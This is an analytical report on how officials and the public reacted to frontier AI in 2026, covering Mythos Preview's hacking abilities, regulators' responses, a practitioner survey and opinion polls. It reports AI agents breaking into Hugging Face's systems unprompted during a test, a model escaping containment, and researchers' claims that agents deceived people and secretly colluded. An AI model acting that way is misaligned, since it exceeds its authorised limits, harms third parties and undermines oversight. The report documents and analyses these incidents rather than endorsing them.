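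In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

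### Banks, ministers and regulators

Officials responsible for banks were among the first to react. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on anonymous sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, so the meeting was easier to arrange than the word "summons" in the Bloomberg headline suggests.

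Anthropic had already been discussing the offensive and defensive abilities of its Mythos model with American officials, according to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Within days, Wall Street banks were testing Mythos themselves (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026)). Officials had warned them about the model, but it might also help them find their own weaknesses before attackers did.

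In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, held urgent talks with the government's National Cyber Security Centre, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Reuters (2026). On 15 April two ministers sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats*. In it, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, but that new models were becoming able to do "work that previously required rare expertise". They told every business to improve its basic security. The government's announcement, carried in WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), cited the AI Security Institute's findings on Mythos. The ministers also wrote that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, or growing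 eightfold in a year, as Tom Quinn reported in the technology news site Digit. This was faster than the institute had estimated in February.

Other authorities followed. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services telling them to follow the security centre's advice on frontier AI. IT Brief UK reported that the Bank of England had begun simulating how such tools could affect financial stability, the European Central Bank had prepared questions for lenders, and Canadian regulators had held a briefing. Anthropic agreed to a request from the Bank of England's governor to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on the weaknesses Mythos had found (CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026)).

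On 22 April a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank of England declared the sector "prepared" for the new models and for the growth and efficiency they could bring, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On 15 May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury were more worried. They wrote in a joint statement that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and scale and lower cost, and they drew attention to firms that had underinvested in basic security. The April group included the firms it was assessing, which is a reason to give its assessment less weight.

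The joint statement went further than the AI Security Institute's published test results. In those tests, the April model usually failed to finish an attack that the institute thought a person could complete in 20 hours. Anthropic's reports of the flaws Mythos had found support the regulators' claim better. A model could be better than specialists at finding flaws and still be worse than them at carrying out a long attack.

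None of this created new rules for banks. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that the joint statement explained how the FCA expected firms to apply existing rules. Two weeks later, Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* that the Bank of England and the FCA were not looking to regulate AI in the sector because the technology was changing so fast.

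### Whether a demonstration did what forecasts had not

Mythos clearly prompted officials to act quickly, but forecasts had helped too. In 2023 they led governments to set up the institute that now tested the model. Without it, British ministers would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's word. The ministers' letter combined a demonstration with a forecast, since it cited a doubling time, which matters mainly for what it implies about later models.

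The demonstration's main effect was to bring in different officials. Earlier warnings had mostly been a concern for people who worked on AI policy. Mythos was also a concern for central bankers, a communications regulator and anyone responsible for keeping a payment system running, who could act under powers they already had. A bank supervisor who learns that attacks are getting cheaper knows whom to write to, while a warning that people might lose control of a future AI system has no obvious recipient.

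This makes it hard to tell how much of the reaction was due to the proof and how much to the subject. Bank chiefs might have gone to the Treasury over a mere forecast of cheap attacks on banks, and might not have gone over a convincing demonstration that a model could deceive its developers. Anthropic also contributed to the reaction by withholding the model and briefing the government. If it had quietly released Mythos to paying customers, officials might have noticed the same capability later.

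The measures governments took in the spring were also easy for them to adopt. They mostly required possible victims to protect themselves and left developers free to build stronger models. Better security is sensible whether or not officials think frontier AI is out of control, so these measures are weak evidence that officials had become more worried about AI itself.

### The break-ins of July and August

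Mythos had shown what an attacker could do with a capable model. In July, during a test of their abilities, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to attack it. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own cybersecurity tests on 30 July. The AI Security Institute published an incident report on 4 August, and two days later WIRED reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also escaped containment.

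Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, describe the incidents as cases in which a model acting with some autonomy exceeded its limits and acted against real systems. They say the incidents showed that AI could carry out a hack from start to finish, deceive people and secretly collude on difficult tasks. But they caution that the published reports varied in detail and rigour, and that outsiders could not tell how much of the agents' behaviour came from badly written test instructions. They also consider it unclear whether incidents at two leading companies within weeks of each other were a coincidence or meant that models had crossed a common threshold of capability.

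The distinction matters for policy. If the main danger is criminals or hostile states using AI, a government can reasonably want its own side to have the best models, because they also help defenders. If the danger is that a model exceeds its instructions, a better model may make things worse even if the government's own side controls it. The July incidents were small examples of the second danger, far from a permanent loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare the behaviour to that of a confused model chasing a test score rather than an adversary with a plan.

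By August more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would soon develop faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of deliberately slowing automated AI development.

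The signatories of the new letter asked for less than those of the 2023 pause letter. They wanted the ability to slow down, because they believed no company or country could do so safely without a way to check on the others. They had also seen unreleased models and daily work that most signatories of earlier letters had not. Outsiders still cannot easily judge their evidence, because most of it is confidential, and people who choose to sign may be more worried than their colleagues. Their employment does not obviously bias them towards alarm, since employees whose pay depends on rapid progress have a reason to stay quiet. But they may also find their work more attractive if they believe it could change the world.

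### Congress and the Pentagon

The reaction in Washington to the Hugging Face attack consisted mostly of requests for information. Advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Such requests can come before new laws or lawsuits but do not commit anyone to either. They show that Republicans as well as Democrats were concerned about the incident.

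The Department of Defense was moving towards faster adoption of AI. Its AI strategy of January 2026 stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. In June, two months after the Mythos announcement, a presidential memorandum directed the department to rewrite its decade-old policy on autonomous weapons and to give soldiers and intelligence analysts frontier models sooner. The government may not have known in January that a model like Mythos was coming, but it knew by June.

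The department's contract negotiations with Anthropic also broke down early in the year, over two restrictions the company wanted on autonomous weapons targeting and mass surveillance of Americans. Within a few months, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin each introduced a bill to put similar restrictions into law, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill on human authority over autonomous weapons.

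The Senate Armed Services Committee approved narrower language in July. It would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting too. American policy already kept AI out of launch decisions, so the provision would make that limit harder to abandon without taking any current ability from the armed forces. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people who work on national security and found almost unanimous support for that limit.

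### A survey of national security practitioners

A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, is the most detailed evidence from 2026 of how people in and around the US government judge advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, helped with it. IST invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 completed the survey, including 16 in interviews. IST offered each participant $150.

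Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked or were working for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Among those with government experience, 47% had been in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress or one of its support agencies. The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries. They were also unusually interested in the subject, since 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form.

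By human-level AI, IST meant a system with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will human-level AI arrive? | Median best guess 2032; 80% expect it by 2035 |
| When will it lead to superintelligence? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| Will reliable warning signs come before human-level AI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical |
| How probable is it that AI will operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
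| How probable is an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% said at least 10% |
| How probable is human extinction caused by AI within 50 years? | Most said less than 1% |
| What probability of catastrophe is acceptable in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said below 1%, 26% said 5% or more, 24% were too uncertain |
| Should AI development favour speed or safety? | 38% balanced, 32% safety, 29% speed |

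The answers about control and catastrophe are consistent only if losing control would usually be survivable. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at one in three, yet only about a quarter put the chance of a catastrophe over a much longer period at one in ten or more. Some may have been thinking of an AI program that escapes its operators temporarily, as happened in July. But *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release about the survey, describes the question as being about AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which would make that reading less likely.

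The press release also reports that 33% of respondents expected this loss of control. The full report instead gives 33% as the median probability that respondents assigned to it. The median would be the same whether everyone answered 33% or the answers ranged from near zero to near certainty, and the actual answers varied widely. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the survey's launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but a median of 33% does not support that.

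IST's most prominent finding, that a majority of national security experts saw the risk of an AI catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate, also needs care. Only 56 people gave a usable answer to both of the questions behind it. Of those, 45% estimated a risk in a higher range than the one they found acceptable, 16% put both in the same range, and 39% estimated a lower risk. The 61% at or above their limit are therefore about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took part. The calculation leaves out people without a definite view of the risk or the limit, who may be less alarmed than those it includes.

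Some of these experts knew military or intelligence work well but struggled to estimate probabilities. IST asked each person for the dates by which each event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The dates should get later as the probability rises. Two people gave them in reverse order, probably because they mislabelled them, and another 17 gave inconsistent dates. The researchers kept only the middle date from those 17.

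On ordinary security questions, the group worried mostly about what enemies would do with AI. Asked for the top three threats to the United States, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. Respondents also expected benefits from AI, most often in cybersecurity (78%) and intelligence analysis (73%). When IST asked which kind of system developers should prioritise, only 10% chose general-purpose models with high autonomy, which is roughly what frontier companies are building.

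### What practitioners think of officials' competence

The evidence about officials' technical understanding comes from one open question, about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Many respondents said the community underestimated the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still", one wrote. Others complained that senior officials lacked the technical expertise to judge what models could do, so they depended on what companies told them and had no independent way to check it. A few thought officials overrated AI in some tasks and underrated it in others.

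These comments are useful because they come from people who know the institutions well, but they can't show how common technical ignorance is. The question was worded as though a gap existed, so even someone with a high opinion of officials would have had to name one. The researchers used language models to help find common themes, then read the answers themselves, and gave few counts for this question. Some comments are too sweeping. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, so the US government had some capacity of its own, though defence and intelligence officials may have found it inadequate.

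The sample is a larger limitation. IST chose whom to invite and participants suggested others, so the group probably overrepresents people who worry about AI or consider it important. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on this danger. Its support doesn't show that anyone changed the results, but people who share its concerns may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the survey. Margins of error don't account for this kind of bias. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of about 9 points. For 56 people it would be about 13 points, so the true share behind the 61% could be below half. The specialist sections had only 42 people on cybersecurity, 42 on nuclear weapons and 25 on chemical and biological weapons.

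IST opened the survey three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed it six days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Some respondents said, without being asked, that their forecasts had shortened in recent months. But IST had not surveyed the same people before April, so it cannot measure how much Mythos changed their minds, or whether the summer's incidents changed them again. The survey is a baseline for later comparisons within this group.

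### Officials as users

Officials were also becoming regular users of AI. Penta Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Six in ten used it at least once a day. They most often used it for background research (42%), writing and editing (40%) and brainstorming (34%).

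Sixty-nine per cent of Republicans used AI daily, compared with 57% of Democrats. Five per cent of Republicans and 13% of Democrats did not use it in their daily work at all. The gap could eventually affect how the parties regulate AI, as Axios suggests, but the published results don't cover how dangerous either group thinks AI is. Republicans might use AI more because their leaders promote it, or because they already trusted it.

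Penta gave its results to Axios, whose report omits the survey dates and how Penta found its respondents. If people who like AI were more likely to answer, the results would be skewed even with a sample as large as 2,060. Gallup's figures for all public employees are much lower. In late 2025, 21% used AI daily or several times a week, up from 10% in 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. Senior staff in Washington probably do more reading and writing than most public employees, which could explain much of the difference.

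The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the summer of 2025, and offices could sign up from January 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Copilot is set up to refuse political requests, such as criticising a party. A staff member who uses it to shorten a memo learns something about its mistakes, but not whether another model can take over a company's network. Daily use could even mislead her if she judges frontier AI by this restricted office product.

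### Danger or strategic asset

Governments' statements in 2026 can support the view that they saw AI as a danger or the view that they saw it as an asset. British regulators warned that frontier models threatened financial stability, while the Pentagon warned of the risk of adopting AI too slowly. Governments' actions are more informative, but many are also ambiguous. The American government helped Anthropic restrict Mythos to vetted companies, which suggests it took the danger seriously. But a government that saw Mythos purely as an asset might also have wanted to keep it from foreign rivals and let American firms repair their systems first.

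A better test of whether officials held the danger view is what they were willing to give up. Officials who did would be expected to sacrifice some capability, for example by slowing development at home or forgoing military uses. Up to the end of August, the clearest American example was the Senate committee's ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, but it sacrificed little because it matched existing policy. The June memorandum sped up military use after officials had learned what Mythos could do. British authorities gave more warnings but avoided new rules for AI in finance.

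Most officials probably accepted that the models were dangerous but thought the danger came mainly from other people using them. If they had seen the models only as assets for winning, they would have had less reason to alarm every business in the country or to tell a leading American company to preserve its records. Fear of other people's use would also explain why officials both warned banks and armed soldiers with the same technology, since both are ways of staying ahead of an attacker.

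The July incidents were harder to fit into this view, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company and had no hostile state behind them. Officials first responded by requesting information, which they could have done whether they saw an isolated fault or a warning of something worse. In IST's survey, conducted before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, 61% of practitioners wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons and 10% were opposed. Such agreements would limit America's weapons as well as its rivals', so this support suggests that at least some people close to government would accept restrictions on their own country.

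## 2026: public concern rises again

In spring 2026, officials were reacting to the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, while polls mostly recorded worries about jobs, schools, privacy and data centres. More Americans expected harm from AI than a year earlier, but much of that change came before the announcement. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, polls about human survival made alarming headlines. The evidence that general concern rose further after July is weaker, partly because few pollsters had asked the same questions before. All the polls below are American.

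### Before July

Quinnipiac University in Connecticut conducts polls by calling random telephone numbers. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), it interviewed 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March. It repeated several questions from April 2025, and asked one of them again in a poll published on 30 September (Quinnipiac University Poll). The 2026 report gives the figures for both April 2025 and March.

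| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm in my daily life | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% | – |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% | – |
| Concerned that AI may make my job obsolete (employed people) | 21% | 30% | – |
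| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% | – |

The March poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the 2025 poll was about as precise, sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 5 points between them, and the rises in expected harm are at least twice that. On the question about daily life, the share without an opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good fell by 4. Most of the increase in pessimism may therefore have come from people who were undecided in 2025, although these totals can't show how individuals' views changed.

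AI use grew over the same eleven months, which is some evidence against the idea that using AI makes people less afraid of it. Trust in the information AI gives hardly changed. In both polls, about a fifth of adults thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time.

In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to the 40% of May 2023. Gallup (2026) describes this as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes, and found the largest shift among young adults. While concern about harm grew, opinions of AI's abilities fell slightly for several tasks, with more Americans than before saying AI did the work about as well as people rather than better.

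Two other poll series hardly changed. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 46% expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 47% at the end of June 2025. On Pew's question about excitement and concern, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, a change that could be due to chance.

The starting dates may explain much of this disagreement. Quinnipiac and Gallup compared 2026 with April and May 2025, whereas YouGov and Pew compared it with June 2025. YouGov had recorded a 6-point rise in pessimism between that April and the end of June. If this rise was real, much of the apparent change in 2026 had happened by the summer of 2025. Pew's flat result in 2026 is weak evidence of when the rise happened, because its series had stayed flat since 2023 even when other measures moved.

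### Jobs, schools and young adults

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. In both years, 5% expected more jobs. Each survey included several thousand people, so the 7-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The share of adults under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, matching the share among people aged 30 to 64. Pew Research Center found that a majority of adults under 30, 55%, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life for the first time. They had been less worried than older adults in 2021 but had now mostly caught up.

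YouGov's April survey also suggests growing concern about work, though less clearly. Among employed people, 41% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, up 10 points from June 2025 but below the 48% recorded in August 2024. Some of this variation may be noise, since employed people make up fewer than half of the respondents in each survey.

Polls differ on whether young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z (adults born in 1997 or later) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. But CBS News (2026), reporting a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in mid-May, found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. CBS suggested that familiarity with AI might explain this, whereas Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics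 at Quinnipiac, had noted in March that young people knew AI tools best and were the least optimistic about work.

The conflict could come from how pollsters find respondents. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and in its April survey 44% of adults under 30 and 44% of those aged 65 and over expected AI to affect society negatively. In a probability panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania in June and July, 47% of the youngest group and 30% of the oldest expected a negative impact. Young people who sign up to answer web surveys may like technology more than other people their age. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the questions also differed, but it is a reason to trust the probability samples more on this point.

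In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, while opinion on health care was almost evenly divided, at 45% to 43%. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of voters in which 63% said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. On job creation, 56% said it hurts and 21% said it helps, but on people's daily lives the negative answers led by only 5 points.

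In 2026, Chapman University in California asked specifically about AI for the first time in its annual survey of Americans' fears. About 52% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, which ranked third, and about 50% feared its effect on the economy, which ranked seventh. The Greek news site Gazzetta reported in the spring that AI had entered the top ten for the first time, but this does not show that concern rose, because these fears could have ranked just as high in 2025.

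### Data centres

Companies need large data centres to train and run AI models. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported it. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of these has much to do with how dangerous the models might be, but Quinnipiac did not offer that as a reason.

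The Annenberg Public Policy Center found at about the same time that only 49% of people opposed new data centres. Its poll let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed them, and 30% did. Among people with a preference, about 70% in Annenberg's poll and 73% in Quinnipiac's were opposed, so most of the 16-point gap between the polls comes from the neutral option.

### A test around Mythos Preview

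The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey comes closest to a before-and-after test of the Mythos announcement. The center asked the same questions of 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and of 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times, so a difference between the waves cannot come from surveying a different set of people.

| | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
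|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) |

Opinion clearly moved only on data centres, where opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years fell slightly, and the interval makes a rise of more than about 2 points unlikely. Support for more regulation may have grown a little, but the data are consistent with no change.

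Mythos Preview therefore did not noticeably increase public pessimism about AI, although bankers and ministers had held urgent meetings about it. Annenberg did not ask whether people had heard of the model. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in general was 78% in the first wave and 76% in the second, so the spring's news did not make more people feel informed. Annenberg's question about the next ten years is also broad, and someone could become more afraid of hackers without changing her mind about AI's overall effect.

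Individual answers changed a good deal even though the totals were stable. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people may have become more worried and others less, or many may have answered a vague question a little differently the second time.

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, three days before interviews for Annenberg's second wave ended. On 21 July, after the interviews had ended, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. Most respondents had probably answered before the attack became public, so the results provide almost no evidence of how people reacted to it.

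### After the July disclosures

Quinnipiac's question about daily life gives the best comparison of opinion before and after the July incidents, and it shows no rise in concern. In the poll published on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 2 points fewer than in March. Sampling error could hide a small increase. The question is also a poor measure of concern about the incidents, because an escaped agent that attacks a technology company does not affect most people's daily lives.

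Questions about AI acting on its own drew more alarm, but Quinnipiac had not asked them in March. In September 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which most worried that models would harm people on their own and a larger share worried that people would use models to harm others. The public thus saw the main danger in what other people do with AI, as most officials seem to have done.

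The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 members of a probability panel from 24 to 28 September. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

Among people with an opinion, about 60% told the Sentience Institute in 2023 that the pace of AI development was too fast, compared with 65% in the 2026 poll. Comparing all respondents exaggerates the increase, because the 2023 figure of 49% included the 19% who were unsure, while almost everyone in the new poll gave an opinion. The two surveys also used different samples and wording, so even the smaller difference may not be a change in attitudes.

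About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same of protecting workers. Boston 25 News reported that about half said so of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. The White House's main argument therefore drew some of the least support, although respondents were not ranking the goals and could call all of them important. The poll also found that 67% disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, and about four in ten trusted neither party on it.

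More Americans wanted AI development to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four views of what American companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, which is consistent with Quinnipiac's result because the stop Quinnipiac described was temporary. Most people in the CBS survey also thought the United States needed AI to compete and should develop it faster than China, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down unless China does too. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards even if these delayed development.

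A survey's publication date can mislead in this period, because people may have answered the questions months earlier. In November Pew published a survey about AI in medicine. It found that 37% thought AI would improve health outcomes, and nearly as many thought it could reduce the quality of care. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* notes that Pew had questioned people in June. The results therefore describe opinion from before OpenAI's disclosure, even though they appeared after a summer and autumn of warnings.

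### Concern about the end of the human race

YouGov has the longest American polling series on human extinction from AI. It asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The first two rows come from YouGov (2023) and YouGov (2023).

| Survey | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (20,810 adults) | 19% | 27% | 46% |
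| November 2023 (1,989 adults) | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| February–March 2026, asked about "a technology" instead of AI | 14% | 26% | 41% |
| March–April 2026 (1,099 adult citizens) | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Public concern about AI was practically the same in April 2026 as three years earlier, although frontier models had progressed from technical tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours. The share of people who called themselves "very concerned" had not grown much.

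YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* describes a survey that does not belong to the series because it asked about technology instead of AI. AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will. But the total was 4 points lower than in the AI survey a month later. Some of that gap could be chance. People may also think of AI when a pollster names it and of phones or social media when one does not. In August 2025, YouGov instead asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war.

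By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned about AI, up from 42% in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share among conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their rise alone would add about 5 points to the national total and bring it to roughly 50%. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that everyone else, including moderates, answered as they had in 2023.

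Concern among liberals may have begun rising before July. Early in the year, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned in YouGov's question about "a technology". In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89% and 78%, so the parties differed more in how strongly they felt than in whether they were worried.

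Other pollsters saw less division. After the Annenberg survey's first wave, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on it, called concern about AI bipartisan. In the second wave, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact. CBS also found in September that views did not closely follow party. But the AP-NORC poll that month found a wider gap, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying that AI development was too fast. Questions about speed may divide the parties more because President Trump had publicly opposed slowing down, and his supporters can worry about AI without agreeing that it is moving too fast.

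Concern about extinction had little effect on voters' political priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so nearly everyone who expected extinction ranked other issues higher.

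Jain's title is harsher than the evidence warrants. People may leave out a danger because it seems far off or because no candidate offers to address it. Some may also have ticked "likely" without firmly believing it. It is hard to tell from a ranking which group people belong to, but AI should have come up more often if many had held the belief firmly.

### Why polls on extinction disagree

Within about a month in the autumn of 2026, surveys reported that 33% of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, that 63% saw at least a "moderate risk", and that 73% were concerned about human survival. These figures could all be accurate.

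The cut-off matters most, because much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing a count of only the strongest answer with one that also includes the second strongest. "At least a moderate risk" combines the top two answers, as does Quinnipiac's 73%, which adds 38% who were very concerned to 35% who were only somewhat concerned. Counting only the strongest answer gives 33% for "high" risk and 38% for Quinnipiac, while counting the top two gives 63% and 73%.

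The remaining difference is partly due to the choice of verb, since people can be very concerned about a risk they consider small. Quinnipiac also asked whether future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Respondents could say yes with very little confidence that this will happen, and a system could threaten human survival without ending it.

In April YouGov found 45% concerned about the end of the human race, 28 points below Quinnipiac's figure. The "not sure" option accounts for about 9 of those points. In YouGov's poll 18% were not sure, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among those who took a position, 55% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, a gap of 19 points.

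The other 19 points could come from the softer wording, five months of news, or the use of telephone interviewers. News is unlikely to explain the whole difference, given YouGov's September results. Even among liberals, the group whose concern had grown, the total was 61% in the same month that Quinnipiac published 73% for the whole population.

The Argument's 27% is lower still because it counts only people who thought extinction likely. For most purposes it is the most useful of these figures because its meaning is the clearest, but it doesn't measure how likely people thought extinction was or when they expected it.

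### Harm to society and harm to oneself

In YouGov's April survey, people judged AI's effect on society more harshly than its effect on themselves.

| Expected effect of AI | On society | On my own life |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | 31% |
| Neither positive nor negative | 17% | 28% |
| Negative | 46% | 28% |
| Not sure | 8% | 12% |

The gap comes mainly from people who expected AI to harm society but to have little or uncertain effect on themselves, rather than from people who find AI useful and fear what it does to everyone else. The share of positive answers was the same for society and for respondents themselves. On another question, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot and only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot, which fits this reading.

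The same happens with work. In that survey 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, 41% of employed people expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job or some of their hours or pay. Quinnipiac found a wider gap, with 70% expecting fewer opportunities in general and 30% of workers concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Fewer workers may have expressed this concern because having a job become obsolete is more severe than losing some hours or pay.

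These answers can be consistent. If everyone expected AI to eliminate one job in five, everyone should predict fewer jobs, and most people could reasonably expect to keep theirs. The gap may also arise partly because people know from experience what a chatbot does for them but learn mostly from the news what AI is doing to the country. The share of workers who feared for their own jobs did rise in Quinnipiac's polls, from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. It had been 24% in May 2023.

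Many people still saw AI as useful in some ways. In Annenberg's first wave, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. This was the only area in either wave where positive answers outnumbered negative ones. Most people expected harm to privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and employment (58%). CBS found that more workers thought AI would make their jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

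The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about the use of AI in science and technology and let respondents agree with more than one statement. About 45% agreed that it would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. But 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expected valuable ones. These shares add up to 121.2%, so at least 21% of respondents expected both.

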